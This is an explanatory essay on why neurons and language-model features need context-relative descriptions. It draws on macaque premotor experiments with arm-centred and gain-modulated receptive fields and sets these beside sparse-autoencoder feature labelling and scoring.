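# Describing neurons and network features relative to context: receptive fields that move with the arm and the tool

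## Receptive fields, preferred stimuli and network features

Neuroscientists describe many neurons by their receptive fields. A receptive field is the set of stimuli, often a region of space or skin, that changes a neuron's firing. Charles Sherrington introduced the term in 1906 for the patch of a dog's skin where stimulation triggered a scratch reflex, and in 1938 Haldan Keffer Hartline applied it to single neurons in the frog retina. Researchers who study artificial neural networks similarly take an internal variable of a network, find the inputs that activate it, and give it a short label such as "names of places or locations". In both fields the description usually mentions only the stimulus. This works poorly for some neurons, because the stimulus they respond to depends on something else, such as the position of the animal's arm.

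In *Visuospatial Properties of Ventral Premotor Cortex*, Graziano, Hu and Gross (1997) recorded one such neuron, S86, in a part of the macaque frontal lobe that helps to plan and carry out movements. The cell responded to touch on the outer side of the upper arm and to the sight of an object nearby. With the arm strapped out to the right, it fired most when a ball approached on the far right, along the last of four paths numbered I to IV. When the experimenters bent the arm to the left and kept the ball and paths the same, it fired most when the ball approached along path III.

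The label "objects near the upper arm" captures the regularity in this neuron's responses across both arm positions. But it doesn't specify a fixed location, so one also has to know where the arm is to predict the response to a ball at a given spot. "Objects on the far right" is correct for only one of the two arm positions. "Objects on path III or IV" covers both observations but omits the regularity that connects them.

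### Recording one neuron

The experimenters lowered a thin tungsten electrode through a guide tube into the cortex and watched the voltage on an oscilloscope. When a spike of the same shape kept recurring, they inferred that they had isolated a single cell. To test touch, they stroked the skin with cotton swabs, pressed it gently and moved the joints, then mapped the receptive field on the skin by repeating whichever stimulus worked best. To test vision, they began with bars, spots and dot patterns on a screen. None of these drove the cells, even with the screen within 10 cm of the eyes, but real objects close to the animal did. A unit's preferred stimulus is the one that drives it most, other things being equal, but in practice experimenters can only identify the best stimulus among those they thought to try.

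For the measurements, a robot arm moved a white ball, 10 cm across, towards the monkey along one of the four paths while the monkey looked at one of three small lights. Graziano and colleagues presented the twelve combinations in mixed order, usually ten times each. They counted spikes per second from 0.2 seconds after the ball started moving until it stopped, and compared that rate with the rate just before it started.

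In symbols, let $r(s,c)$ be the average response to stimulus $s$ in context $c$, and $r_0(c)$ the rate without a stimulus. Context here means whatever else an experimenter could vary while the stimulus stays the same: arm position, a tool in the hand, the task, or, for a language model, the preceding text. The receptive field and the preferred stimulus are then

$$RF(c) = \{\, s : r(s,c) \neq r_0(c) \,\}, \qquad s^*(c) = \arg\max_s r(s,c).$$

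Both expressions contain $c$, which ordinary descriptions omit because the procedure holds it constant. In the macaque experiment, a bolt held the head and Velcro strips held the arm, and the experimenters moved the arm only between blocks of trials. A single block gives four firing rates with a peak at path IV, and an experimenter couldn't tell from those rates that the peak would be elsewhere with the arm bent. An experimenter who never adjusted the arm holder would have reported that the neuron preferred the far right of space.

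### Units, activation vectors and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the computation as $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, where each layer's vector is a function of the previous layer's. An artificial unit, which researchers often call a neuron, is one entry in this vector. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats it as a function that takes a text and returns one number. That number corresponds to a biological neuron's firing rate, but researchers can read every entry directly for any text, without electrodes.

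Single units turned out to be less informative than hoped, because most are "polysemantic", meaning they respond in contexts that have little in common. One example is the first unit of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. On Neuronpedia, an online database of network internals, one automatically generated label for this unit covers both mentions of a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals.

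A common explanation is that networks encode concepts in combinations of units. Suppose a two-unit layer represents concept A by the vector (0.8, 0.6) and concept B by (0.6, −0.8). A researcher who records only the first unit finds that it responds at 0.8 to A and 0.6 to B, and concludes that it is mixed. If she instead multiplies each activation vector entry by entry with (0.8, 0.6) and adds the results, she gets 1 for A and 0 for B, which separates the two concepts. A layer may also represent more concepts than it has units. Their directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a reading along one of them picks up a little of the others.

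A feature is an internal variable of this kind, usually a direction in activation space, that researchers try to interpret. Joshi and colleagues define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, so showing that the subspace means anything to a person requires further evidence.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

If researchers know which property they are looking for, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. To test whether a layer carries information about refusal, they collect prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, and fit weights $w$ and a bias $b$ so that, for the layer's activations $a$, $w \cdot a + b$ is positive for refusals and negative otherwise. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, researchers can decode refusal from that layer, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the information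 there.

A sparse autoencoder needs no such list of properties. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of few features from a large dictionary. In the standard form that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out, an encoder turns the activation vector $a$ into feature activations $h$, a decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation $\hat a$, and training makes a combined cost small:

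$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E a + b_E), \qquad \hat a = W_D h + b_D, \qquad \text{cost} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises total feature activation, so that most entries of $h$ end up at zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studied autoencoders with dictionaries of up to 131,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time.

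Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction $d$ to its activations, so that $a$ becomes $a + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Google PAIR gives the example of strengthening a cat feature in $h$, running the decoder, putting the altered vector back in the model and watching how the response changes. This tests the feature's effect on the output, which a probe or an activation record can't do because they only show what correlates with the feature.

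### Automatic labelling

A dictionary of 131,000 features is far too large for people to describe by hand, so researchers usually have another language model write the descriptions. This method goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Later work adapted the method to sparse autoencoders.

Labelling features starts with running a large body of text through the model and recording where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens, in sequences of 256. For each feature, they then showed the labelling model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths given. Choosing only the passages with the strongest activations tends to produce concise, specific labels that miss the weaker cases, while sampling evenly across all strengths can produce labels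 too broad to mean much. Recent work often compromises between the two methods. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the range of activation.

The labelling model is then generally instructed to write a single description. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which works with images and text, the model is given at most five examples and has to complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ..." without hedging. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a judging model rate whether an explanation gives one clear and specific account of all the examples, and instructs it to reject features that mix unrelated meanings. Labelling has also become much cheaper. EleutherAI, the research organisation behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, put the cost of labelling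 1.5 million GPT-2 features at 1,300 dollars with an open model, compared with some 200,000 dollars with earlier methods.

The last step is to score the label. In OpenAI's original method, simulation, a model is given only the label and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute and treat the label as a classifier. In "detection", the scoring model is given whole passages and picks out those that activate the feature. Given a label about the tight end position in American football, it should accept a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In "fuzzing", some words in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. The simplest score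 is the share of test passages that the model classifies correctly using the label, so 45 correct out of 50 gives a score of 0.9.

These scores are noisy for individual features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on the same features with fresh random draws of examples. The ten best-scoring features of one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best of another under either simulation or detection, although the average over all features barely changed. The score next to a particular label is therefore a rough indication.

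One feature of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model from Meta, has two labels on its Neuronpedia page. The first is "programming and applications". The second describes words that invoke a tool, such as the tool names "Search" and "Calculator" or the key "action_input". A model working as an agent writes such words when it calls an outside program. The feature is active on about one token in 4,300 and belongs to a dictionary of 131,072 features that the researcher Andy Arditi made available.

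If the label "programming and applications" is right, the feature should be active on a textbook chapter about sorting algorithms but not when an agent calls "Search" to look up a restaurant. The tool label predicts the opposite. It also would not cover every occurrence of "search", since the word is a tool name only when the surrounding text makes it one. The page lists no activating passages that could show which label fits better, and the words that the feature makes more likely in the output, including "bouquet" and "repository", have no obvious theme.

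A feature can have two different labels without having two meanings, because one labelling model may have been wrong or may have seen different examples. Such disagreements are easy to find. For a single feature of the model Gemma 2B, Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page lists "names of places or locations" from one labelling model and a description about economic negotiations from another.

### The claim in a fixed description

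A fixed description is a label that mentions only the stimulus and is meant to hold in every context. It picks out a set $D$ of stimuli, those that fit the label, and claims that

$$\text{for every context } c: \quad r(s,c) > \theta \ \text{ exactly when } \ s \in D,$$

where $\theta$ is the level above which one counts the unit as active. A weaker form requires only that the preferred stimulus $s^*(c)$ stay the same in every context. The response may then grow or shrink with the context without making the label false. A context-relative description replaces the single set $D$ with a rule that gives a set $D(c)$ for each context, as "near the upper arm" does for neuron S86.

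For text, what the claim means depends on where one draws the line between stimulus and context. If the stimulus is the current word and the context is everything before it, "programming and applications" is a fixed description and the tool label is partly a rule about context. If the stimulus is the whole passage, there is no preceding text left to vary, so any label that predicts the activations correctly is fixed by definition.

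The claim also covers only what activates the feature. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron could help to capitalise the next word or to count sentences, and its label would be the same in either case. A fixed description of a feature's effect would add the claim that steering with the feature changes the output in the same way whatever the preceding text. Anthropic (2026) has introduced the natural language autoencoder, which does not use fixed labels. It describes one activation vector at a time in words, and each description applies only to that vector, not to the next input.

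A high score does not show that a label is right in every context, because the score is an average over the contexts that happen to appear in the test passages. If $p(c)$ is the share of passages with context $c$, the overall accuracy is $\sum_c p(c)\,\text{accuracy}(c)$. If a context makes up one per cent of the passages, being wrong throughout that context lowers a label's overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

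## Neurons whose visual fields move with the arm

In most visual areas of the brain, a neuron responds to light on one patch of the retina, so the region of space that drives it shifts whenever the eyes move. The neuron's reference frame is the eye, because the region is fixed relative to the eye. By 1992 Giacomo Rizzolatti's group had found that many neurons in the ventral premotor cortex, the part of the frontal lobe where neuron S86 lies, have receptive fields that don't move with the eyes. The researchers trained a monkey to look at a small light and moved objects towards the animal, both inside and outside a neuron's receptive field. They then moved the light, so that the monkey looked elsewhere, and repeated the test. Most of the fields stayed in the same place.

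This ruled out the eye as the reference frame for those neurons but didn't identify the right one, because the experimenters had varied only the direction of gaze. Graziano and colleagues pointed out that the fields might have been anchored to the head, the chest, the arm or even the frame of the monkey's chair. Fogassi, Gallese and colleagues (1996), in *Coding of peripersonal space in inferior premotor cortex (area F4)*, ruled out landmarks in the room as the reference frame. Of the 110 neurons they studied, 94 had a field that stayed in the same place near the body wherever the eyes pointed, and moving the monkey to another part of the room did not change where the field lay relative to the animal. In ten neurons the field followed the eyes, and the results for the other six were unclear.

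Experimenters can find out which body part a visual field is tied to by moving each part and checking whether the field moves with it. In *Coding of visual space by premotor neurons* (1994), Graziano, Yap and Gross reported that visual fields near the hand or arm moved when the arm moved but not when the eye moved. They called such fields arm-centred. The 1997 study that includes neuron S86 extended the test to the head and to more cells.

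### Moving the eyes, the arm and the head

Graziano and colleagues recorded from 604 neurons in three monkeys, one under anaesthesia and two awake. They classed 31 per cent as bimodal, meaning that the cell responded to both touch and the sight of an object. The visual field of these cells extends outwards from the patch of skin where they respond to touch. Of 73 cells mapped with hand-held objects, 34 gave a sustained response only within 5 cm of the body and another 29 only within 20 cm. For one cell with a touch field on the eyebrows, they doubled the width of the approaching card and, in another test, covered one eye. Neither changed how the response grew as the card came nearer, so the response did not simply depend on the size of the image on the retina.

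In the main experiment, the three lights stood 20 degrees apart at eye level, 28.5 cm in front of the monkey. Each trial began when one of them started blinking. Once the monkey looked at it, the blinking stopped, and 0.3 to 0.6 seconds later the robot moved the ball 10 cm towards the animal. If the monkey kept looking at the light until it went out, it received a little apple juice. The four paths ran 10 cm above the arms, so the ball never touched the skin. For some cells, the experimenters repeated the blocks for both arm positions to check whether order mattered, and the pattern was always the same.

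With about ten trials per path, the highest average could change from one path to another by chance. Graziano and colleagues therefore used a contrast test. Let $m_j$ be the average rate on path $j$ with the arm on the right, $m'_j$ the rate with the arm on the left, and $\bar m$ and $\bar m'$ the averages over all four paths. The test takes the first pattern as a set of weights, $w_j = m_j - \bar m$, and splits the second pattern into a part that resembles the first and a remainder:

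$$m'_j = \bar m' + b\,w_j + e_j .$$

The scale factor $b$ is the value that minimizes the remainders $e_j$. If the response doubles on every path, $b$ is 2 and the remainders are zero. The statistic $F_{\text{match}}$ compares the matching part with the variation between trials, and $F_{\text{residual}}$ does the same for the remainder. The researchers counted a field as having moved if $F_{\text{residual}}$ was significant. They counted it as having stayed in place only if $F_{\text{match}}$ was significant and $F_{\text{residual}}$ was not.

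When S86's arm moved from right to left, $F_{\text{match}}$ was 31.89 and $F_{\text{residual}}$ was 50.79, both significant. The two patterns overlapped because the field was wide enough to include both path III and path IV, but the peak had moved. When the arm stayed still and the monkey's gaze moved from the left light to the centre one, $F_{\text{match}}$ was 52.69 and $F_{\text{residual}}$ was 1.03. For the right-hand light, the values were 177.98 and 2.87. Neither of these residuals was significant.

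A significant residual shows only that the pattern changed shape, and a sideways shift is one possible cause. Another cell responded to touch anywhere on the arm. With the arm on the right, it fired most on path IV. When the experimenters bent the arm to the left, across the body, the visual field grew to cover paths II to IV. "Near the arm" describes this cell well in both positions, although the field expanded along with the region the arm occupied.

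For cells with a touch field on the face, the robot used five paths at eye level, and the experimenters turned the monkey's head 15 degrees. In the results for both groups below, "activity changed" means that the cell's resting rate, its response to the ball, or both differed significantly between positions.

| What the experimenters moved | Arm cells: field moved | Arm cells: activity changed | Face cells: field moved | Face cells: activity changed |
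|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0 of 31 | 18 of 31 (58%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Head | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 0 of 20 |
| Arm | 19 of 27 (70%) | 10 of 27 (37%) | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The reference frame therefore depends on where the cell responds to touch. The visual fields of three face cells moved with the eyes, but only partly. None of the arm cells had fields that moved with the head, but this is weak evidence because only four were tested.

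The activity columns need careful reading because a larger response after a field moves may only mean that the field's centre now lies on one of the robot's paths. Graziano and colleagues therefore could not test whether arm position changed the size of an arm cell's response, and the 37 per cent refers only to the resting rate. The same applies to head position in face cells. The effects of gaze are easier to interpret because the arm cells' fields did not move with it. Of the 18 arm cells that gaze affected, eight changed in response size, six in resting rate and four in both. So in 12 of the 31 cells, the response grew or shrank with gaze while the field stayed in place, which is roughly what neuroscientists call gain modulation.

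These changes in activity may help explain how the brain constructs the fields. To locate an object relative to the arm, the brain needs the angles of the eyes in the head, of the head on the trunk, and of the arm at the shoulder and elbow. It needs only the angle of the eyes to locate an object relative to the head. Arm cells' activity varied with all three kinds of signal, while face cells' activity varied only with gaze. Graziano and colleagues took this as strong support for the idea that the brain uses these signals to build the fields.

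The figure of 70 per cent is probably too low. Eight arm cells seemed to have stationary fields, but when the experimenters retested five of them with hand-held objects, all five fields moved with the arm. One neuron shows how tests with the robot could miss this movement. It responded to touch on the inner side of the upper arm and to objects within about 10 cm of that skin. With the arm on the right, it responded well to the ball on path III. With the arm on the left, the strongest part of the field lay between the arm and the chest, where none of the robot's paths reached, so the cell fired only a few spikes. Someone with only the robot data would have concluded that moving the arm weakened the response and left the field in place.

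In all, 24 of the 26 cells tested by hand (92 per cent) had fields that moved with the arm. An experimenter holding a ball can search the space around the arm more thoroughly than a robot limited to four paths, but cannot repeat a movement exactly and can see where the arm is. *Spatial maps for the control of movement* (Graziano and Gross, 1998) states that the field moves with the arm in "almost all" such cells, which fits the hand-held tests better than the robot data.

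Area 7b in the parietal lobe, which sends signals to the ventral premotor cortex, also has bimodal neurons, which respond to both touch and sight, but the Princeton group found that their visual fields did not move with the arm. Graziano and Gross suggested that area 7b is an earlier stage of processing, and that the premotor cortex uses its signals to build fields that follow a body part.

### How far the fields move

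Four paths and two arm positions give only a rough measure of distance. S86's visual field moved by one path, about as far as the touch field did, but the experiment could not distinguish a field that followed the arm exactly from one that lagged a little behind. Graziano (1999), in *Where is my arm?*, used a finer measure. If $R_1$ to $R_4$ are the average firing rates on the four paths, the centre of mass of the response is

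$$CM = \frac{R_1 + 2R_2 + 3R_3 + 4R_4}{R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + R_4},$$

and the shift index is the difference between the centres of mass for the two arm positions. For one neuron with a touch field on the forearm and hand, the centre was at 2.78 with the arm on the right and 2.30 with it on the left, which gives a shift of 0.48. The peak of the same cell moved a whole path, from 3 to 2. The index is smaller because firing on the other paths counts as well, and any firing that is the same on all four pulls both centres towards the middle.

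Across 36 neurons the average shift was 0.18, with individual values from −0.09 to 0.78, so some fields hardly moved. Part of this variation is anatomical. Bending the arm moves the hand further than the upper arm, so fields next to different parts of the arm should shift by different amounts. Graziano described the fields as moving "in rough correspondence with the arm" and proposed that a group of such neurons could indicate where an object is relative to the arm. The description "near the arm" is accurate for the population but overstates how closely some individual cells follow the limb.

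### Seeing an object or preparing to flinch

About a third of the premotor neurons that Graziano and colleagues recorded in awake monkeys also fired during the animal's own movements. This suggests another explanation for the moving fields. If the monkey was about to pull its arm away from the ball, activity related to that movement would depend on where the arm was and could look like a visual field that follows the arm.

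Several observations count against the flinch explanation. The monkeys had spent weeks getting used to the robot and made no visible response to the ball. In the anaesthetised monkey, bimodal neurons still responded to objects, and arm position had a similar effect. Another 41 neurons fired during voluntary movements but did not respond to touch or sight. If flinching explained the responses, approaching objects should have driven these neurons too. The researchers also moved an object up to the touch fields of 21 bimodal neurons in the dark, where the noise of the robot's motors gave warning of the touch. Twenty did not respond to the sound, and the other responded to any sound. So the responses seem to be sensory, although the same neurons may also help to guide movement.

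### How the brain tracks the arm

The brain can locate a limb by sight and by proprioception, the sense of position that comes from the muscles and joints. To separate the two, Graziano recorded from the 36 neurons with the arm in view and with the arm hidden under an opaque plastic barrier. Hiding the arm reduced the average shift from 0.18 to 0.08, which was still significantly above zero. In the neuron described above, the shift fell from 0.48 to 0.29. Proprioception alone can therefore move the field, but vision also contributes in most of these cells.

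For 17 of the neurons, he then kept the monkey's real arm still beneath the barrier and placed a taxidermied monkey arm on top of the barrier. Moving the stuffed arm shifted the visual fields by 0.12 on average, in the same direction as the arm. Information about this movement could have come only from vision, and proprioception signaled that nothing had moved.

An average of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.06 is modest evidence, but the pattern across neurons is more convincing. Graziano estimated the contribution of vision for each cell by taking the shift with the real arm in view and subtracting the shift with it covered. This estimate correlated at 0.84 with the shift that the false arm caused. In two neurons the estimate was negative, because their fields moved more when the monkey could not see its arm. These fields moved in the opposite direction to the false arm, as expected if seeing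 it had the same effect as seeing the real arm.

Later recordings in area 5 of the parietal lobe showed that such cells can respond selectively to a realistic arm in a plausible position. The experimenters measured steady firing while they placed the hidden real arm and the visible false arm on the left or the right. The false arm's position affected 29 per cent of 173 neurons. It had a clear effect on firing averaged over groups of 15 to 20 neurons, but there was no such effect with a strip of white paper of the same size, a slice of apple where the hand would have been, a false arm placed backwards or a left arm on the right shoulder. In four of five neurons tested, brushing the real and false hands at the same time made the neuron sensitive to the false arm's position, much as this procedure makes people feel that a rubber hand is their own. In one neuron shown in detail, brushing the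 two hands out of step removed the effect.

In these experiments the false arm lay either directly over the real one or well to the side. Qi, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural dynamics of causal inference in the macaque frontoparietal circuit*, varied the mismatch in steps. Three monkeys reached for targets with a hidden arm while watching a virtual arm that moved with it but was rotated by up to 45 degrees. When the mismatch was small, the monkeys reached as if their real arm lay partway towards the virtual one. This error grew with the mismatch up to about 20 degrees, then levelled off or shrank. The pattern fit a statistical model in which the animal estimates how likely it is that the seen and felt positions come from one arm, and combines them accordingly.

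Qi and colleagues recorded 412 premotor and 238 parietal neurons during the task. In about 12 per cent of the premotor neurons and 8 per cent of the parietal ones, activity varied with the model's estimate of how likely the two signals were to have a common source. The researchers could decode this estimate from the premotor population even before the target appeared, but not from the parietal one. They did not map visual fields around the arm, so their results bear only indirectly on the moving fields. But if those fields depend on the same estimate, they should shift with a false arm that is slightly out of place, but hardly at all with one that is far away.

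If S86 resembles the neurons that Graziano tested with the false arm, a more precise description is that its field lies near where the brain estimates the arm to be, based on sight and proprioception. That estimate normally matches the arm's actual position, so only an experiment that makes the two senses conflict can show which one the field follows: the estimated position or the actual one.

### The dispute over gaze

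In 1993 another laboratory reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the eyes. Two monkeys pressed a switch and looked at a small spot on a video screen while a second spot appeared elsewhere. When the second spot dimmed, the monkey had to release the switch quickly to earn a reward. The experimenters kept the second spot at fixed places and moved the first, so that only the direction of gaze changed. In 90 per cent of the ventral premotor neurons, the response to a spot at a given place on the screen varied significantly with gaze.

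Part of the disagreement comes from what each laboratory measured. A response at one location can change with gaze because the field has moved or because the whole response has become stronger or weaker. Graziano and colleagues also found that gaze altered the activity of 58 per cent of the arm cells and 88 per cent of the face cells they tested, which they considered consistent with the 1993 report. They objected to the report's suggestion that premotor fields move with the eye, noting that the evidence for it was three example neurons with fields that moved and one with a field that did not.

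They also argued that the two laboratories had probably studied different cells. The 1993 experiment used neurons that were active during a switch task, and it apparently did not test whether they responded to touch. Patterns on a screen did not drive the bimodal neurons, so an experimenter with only a video screen would have missed most of them. This explanation is plausible, and the ten neurons with eye-centred fields that Fogassi and colleagues found suggest that the region contains both kinds.

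Gaze changed the activity of 17 of the 60 neurons that Fogassi and colleagues tested for this effect. They cautioned that the neck muscles on one side also tensed when the monkey looked that way, so the activity might have reflected neck tension instead. Graziano and colleagues could separate the effects of the eyes and neck in one face cell. Its resting rate was highest when the eyes pointed 15 degrees to the left of the head, and it stayed the same when the experimenters turned the head but kept that angle, so eye position made the difference in this neuron.

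Almost all these experiments required a monkey to hold its gaze still, which animals seldom do for long outside a laboratory. Graziano and Gross (1998), in *Visual responses with and without fixation*, therefore tested 46 bimodal neurons both during the fixation task and with the eyes free to move. The fields stayed in the same place near the body. Fourteen neurons responded significantly more strongly without the task, and three responded significantly more strongly with it. Two had no significant visual response while the monkey was fixating but had a clear receptive field when it was not.

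To rule out an effect of the light, the researchers compared trials in which it stayed on with trials in which it went out, and 42 of 44 neurons responded equally in both. They also trained the monkeys to look at an unlit target every ten seconds, so that the two conditions differed only in the expectation of juice. Seven of 15 neurons again responded more strongly without the task, and one responded more weakly. Graziano and Gross suggested that the task drew the monkey's attention away from the approaching object.

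This affects the interpretation of the 1993 results, because those monkeys had to watch for the second spot to dim, whereas the ball in the Princeton experiments never mattered to the animal. Responses can differ between such tasks even if the stimulus and the receptive field are the same. The fixation study did not use the switch task or record from the neurons in the earlier report, so it cannot show whether those neurons' fields moved with the eyes. It does show that bimodal neurons' fields near the body persist when the monkey looks around freely.

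## Moving fields and scaled responses

The premotor laboratories' disagreement about gaze was partly about whether receptive fields had moved or responses had only changed in strength. Writing the response as an equation distinguishes these two possibilities. It also shows how neurons whose fields stay in place can together produce a field that moves.

### Four effects of context

Let $s$ be the position of an object on a line running from left to right, and let the context $c$ be the position of the arm on the same line, with the eyes and head still. In the simplest cases, the context has one of four effects on the response $r(s,c)$:

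| Effect of context | Response | Preferred stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| None | $f(s)$ | stays the same |
| Added constant | $f(s) + g(c)$ | stays the same |
| Gain modulation | $f(s)\,g(c)$, with $g(c) > 0$ | stays the same |
| Moving field | $f(s - kc)$ | shifts by $k$ times the arm's movement |

The function $f$ is the neuron's tuning curve, which gives its response at each position. An added constant raises or lowers the response by the same amount everywhere, as happens when only the resting rate changes. Gain modulation multiplies the response by the same factor everywhere. Neither change moves the position that gives the strongest response. In a moving field, $k$ measures how closely the field follows the arm. If the arm moves 30 cm, the peak moves $30k$ cm. At $k = 0$ the field stays fixed relative to the eyes, and at $k = 1$ it is fully arm-centred. At intermediate values it moves with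 the arm but not as far.

The contrast test from the premotor experiments can distinguish a moving field from the other cases. An added constant changes only the average response $\bar m'$, while gain modulation changes both $\bar m'$ and the scale factor $b$. Only a moving field leaves a remainder beyond noise, because no single factor can turn a curve that peaks on the right into one that peaks on the left.

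Many real responses fit none of the four equations exactly. One premotor field widened when the experimenters bent the monkey's arm across its body. A field can move and change in strength at the same time, which gives $f(s - kc)\,g(c)$. It can also follow vertical movements more closely than horizontal ones.

The classification also depends on how one measures $s$. A neuron that always responds to the same patch of retina has a fixed field if $s$ is a position on the retina, but a field that moves with the eyes if $s$ is a position on a screen. This doesn't matter in the arm example, because the eyes and head are still. In experiments on gaze, "the field moved" is ambiguous unless one says what it moved relative to.

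### A worked example

Suppose a neuron fires at up to 40 spikes per second, and its tuning curve is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The arm is at −15 or +15 cm, and an object appears at −15, 0 or +15 cm. All six combinations are equally common. If the field is fully arm-centred, the response is

$$r(s,c) = 40\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-c)^2}{2 \times 10^2}\right),$$

which is 40 for an object at the arm's position, 13.0 for an object 15 cm away and 0.4 for one 30 cm away. For comparison, take a second neuron with the same tuning curve centred at 0 cm, whose gain is 0.5 when the arm is on the left and 1 when it is on the right.

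| Neuron | Arm position | Object at −15 cm | Object at 0 cm | Object at +15 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving field | −15 cm | 40.0 | 13.0 | 0.4 |
| Moving field | +15 cm | 0.4 | 13.0 | 40.0 |
| Moving field | average | 20.2 | 13.0 | 20.2 |
| Gain modulation | −15 cm | 6.5 | 20.0 | 6.5 |
| Gain modulation | +15 cm | 13.0 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
| Gain modulation | average | 9.7 | 30.0 | 9.7 |

An experimenter who ignores the arm's position sees only the average responses. For the neuron with the moving field, these form two humps of about 20 with a dip of 13 between them, so the neuron appears to have two preferred places and a weak response to each. It never responds this way in either arm position. For the gain-modulated neuron, the average curve has the right shape and peaks in the right place.

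The best prediction that mentions only the stimulus is the average response $\bar r(s)$. The share of the variance that it explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_s\big(\bar r(s)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}_{s,c}\big(r(s,c)\big)}.$$

This ratio is 11.6 divided by 272.4, or about 4 per cent, for the moving field, and 91.2 divided by 131.6, or about 69 per cent, for the gain-modulated neuron. The gain-modulated neuron's remaining 31 per cent comes entirely from changes in response strength, so a fixed description still gives the right location for its field.

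These percentages depend on how often each context occurs. If the arm were at −15 cm in nine trials out of ten, a fixed description of the moving field would explain about 66 per cent of the variance, even though the neuron would be the same.

Testing only one object position can also mislead. With the object at 0 cm, the arm-centred neuron fires at 13 spikes per second in both arm positions, so the arm seems to have no effect. With the object at +15 cm, its rate falls from 40 to 0.4 spikes per second when the arm moves left, but a neuron with a stationary field would show the same drop if its gain were very low in the left arm position.

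### Gain fields in area 7a

Some of the best-known examples of gain modulation come from area 7a, in the parietal lobe. Andersen, Essick and Siegel reported them in 1985, and Andersen and Zipser describe the method and a larger set of results in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (1988).

With the monkey's head fixed and its eyes straight ahead, the experimenters mapped a neuron's receptive field with a flashed stimulus and chose the place on the retina that gave the strongest response. The monkey then looked at nine points in turn, spaced 20 degrees apart, and the experimenters moved the stimulus each time so that it fell on that same place. One neuron responded strongly when the monkey looked up and to the left, less when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked down and to the right. The experimenters called this pattern of nine responses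 a gain field.

Nine responses to one retinal location cannot show whether the field itself has moved. The researchers therefore also tested positions along a whole line through the centre of the field, with the eyes in two or more directions. In the four neurons they plotted, gaze changed the strength of the response but left the peak at the same place on the retina. They described the firing rate as a product,

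$$A = G(e_x, e_y) \times W(r_x, r_y),$$

where $W$ is the tuning curve for the horizontal and vertical position on the retina, and $G$ is a gain that depends on the horizontal and vertical position of the eyes.

Moving the eyes also moves the image of the room across the retina, which could have changed the response. The researchers made many of the recordings in darkness, with only the stimulus and the fixation point visible. In a lit room, they used prisms to make the monkey turn its eyes while the background's image stayed in the same place on the retina. The effect of gaze remained in 11 of the 12 neurons they tested this way.

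Of the 87 neurons with complete maps, 16 had no gain field for the visual response. In 39 per cent of the others, a tilted plane described the gain well, meaning the response rose steadily as the eyes moved in one direction. Another 38 per cent followed a plane only roughly, and 23 per cent showed no such trend. The neurons in this last group usually responded most at one particular eye position.

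The response of a neuron with a gain field carries information about a stimulus's location relative to the head, because that location is approximately the sum of the retinal position and the eye position. In one of Andersen and Zipser's examples, a neuron responds best to a stimulus 20 degrees below straight ahead, measured from the head, when the monkey is also looking down, but responds little to a stimulus in the same place when the eyes are elsewhere. The researchers never found a neuron in area 7a that signalled a location relative to the head at every eye position, and concluded that this information is available only from many neurons together.

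Gain fields are also common outside area 7a. *Characteristics of Eye-Position Gain Field Populations Determine Geometry of Visual Space* lists reports of them from across the visual cortex, including the primary visual area, and suggests they may occur throughout it.

### A network that developed gain fields

In 1988 Zipser and Andersen trained an artificial network to convert a stimulus's position on the retina into its position relative to the head. The input was a 10-by-10 grid of units with receptive fields spaced 8 degrees apart, plus four units that signalled eye position. The researchers did not specify how the layer of hidden units between the input and output units should respond.

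The network started with random connections. After each example, the researchers used back-propagation to adjust every connection in the direction that reduced the difference between the output and the correct answer. After about 1,000 examples, the typical error was smaller than the 8-degree spacing of the input fields. The hidden units had receptive fields that stayed in place on the retina, and their responses grew or shrank roughly linearly with horizontal and vertical eye position, a pattern called a planar gain field.

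The gain modulation comes from the way the units add their inputs. If $u(r)$ is the total input from the retina and $v(e)$ is the total from the eye-position units plus the threshold, the output is

$$o = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(r) + v(e))}}.$$

This function is an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. When the total input is well below zero, the output is close to $e^{u(r)}\,e^{v(e)}$, so the unit effectively multiplies the two signals although it only adds its inputs. In the nearly straight middle part of the curve, eye position just adds a constant. Near the top, the unit is close to its maximum rate, so a larger eye-position signal makes the visual response smaller. The same mechanism can therefore produce an added constant, an increase in gain or a decrease in gain, depending on how active the unit already is.

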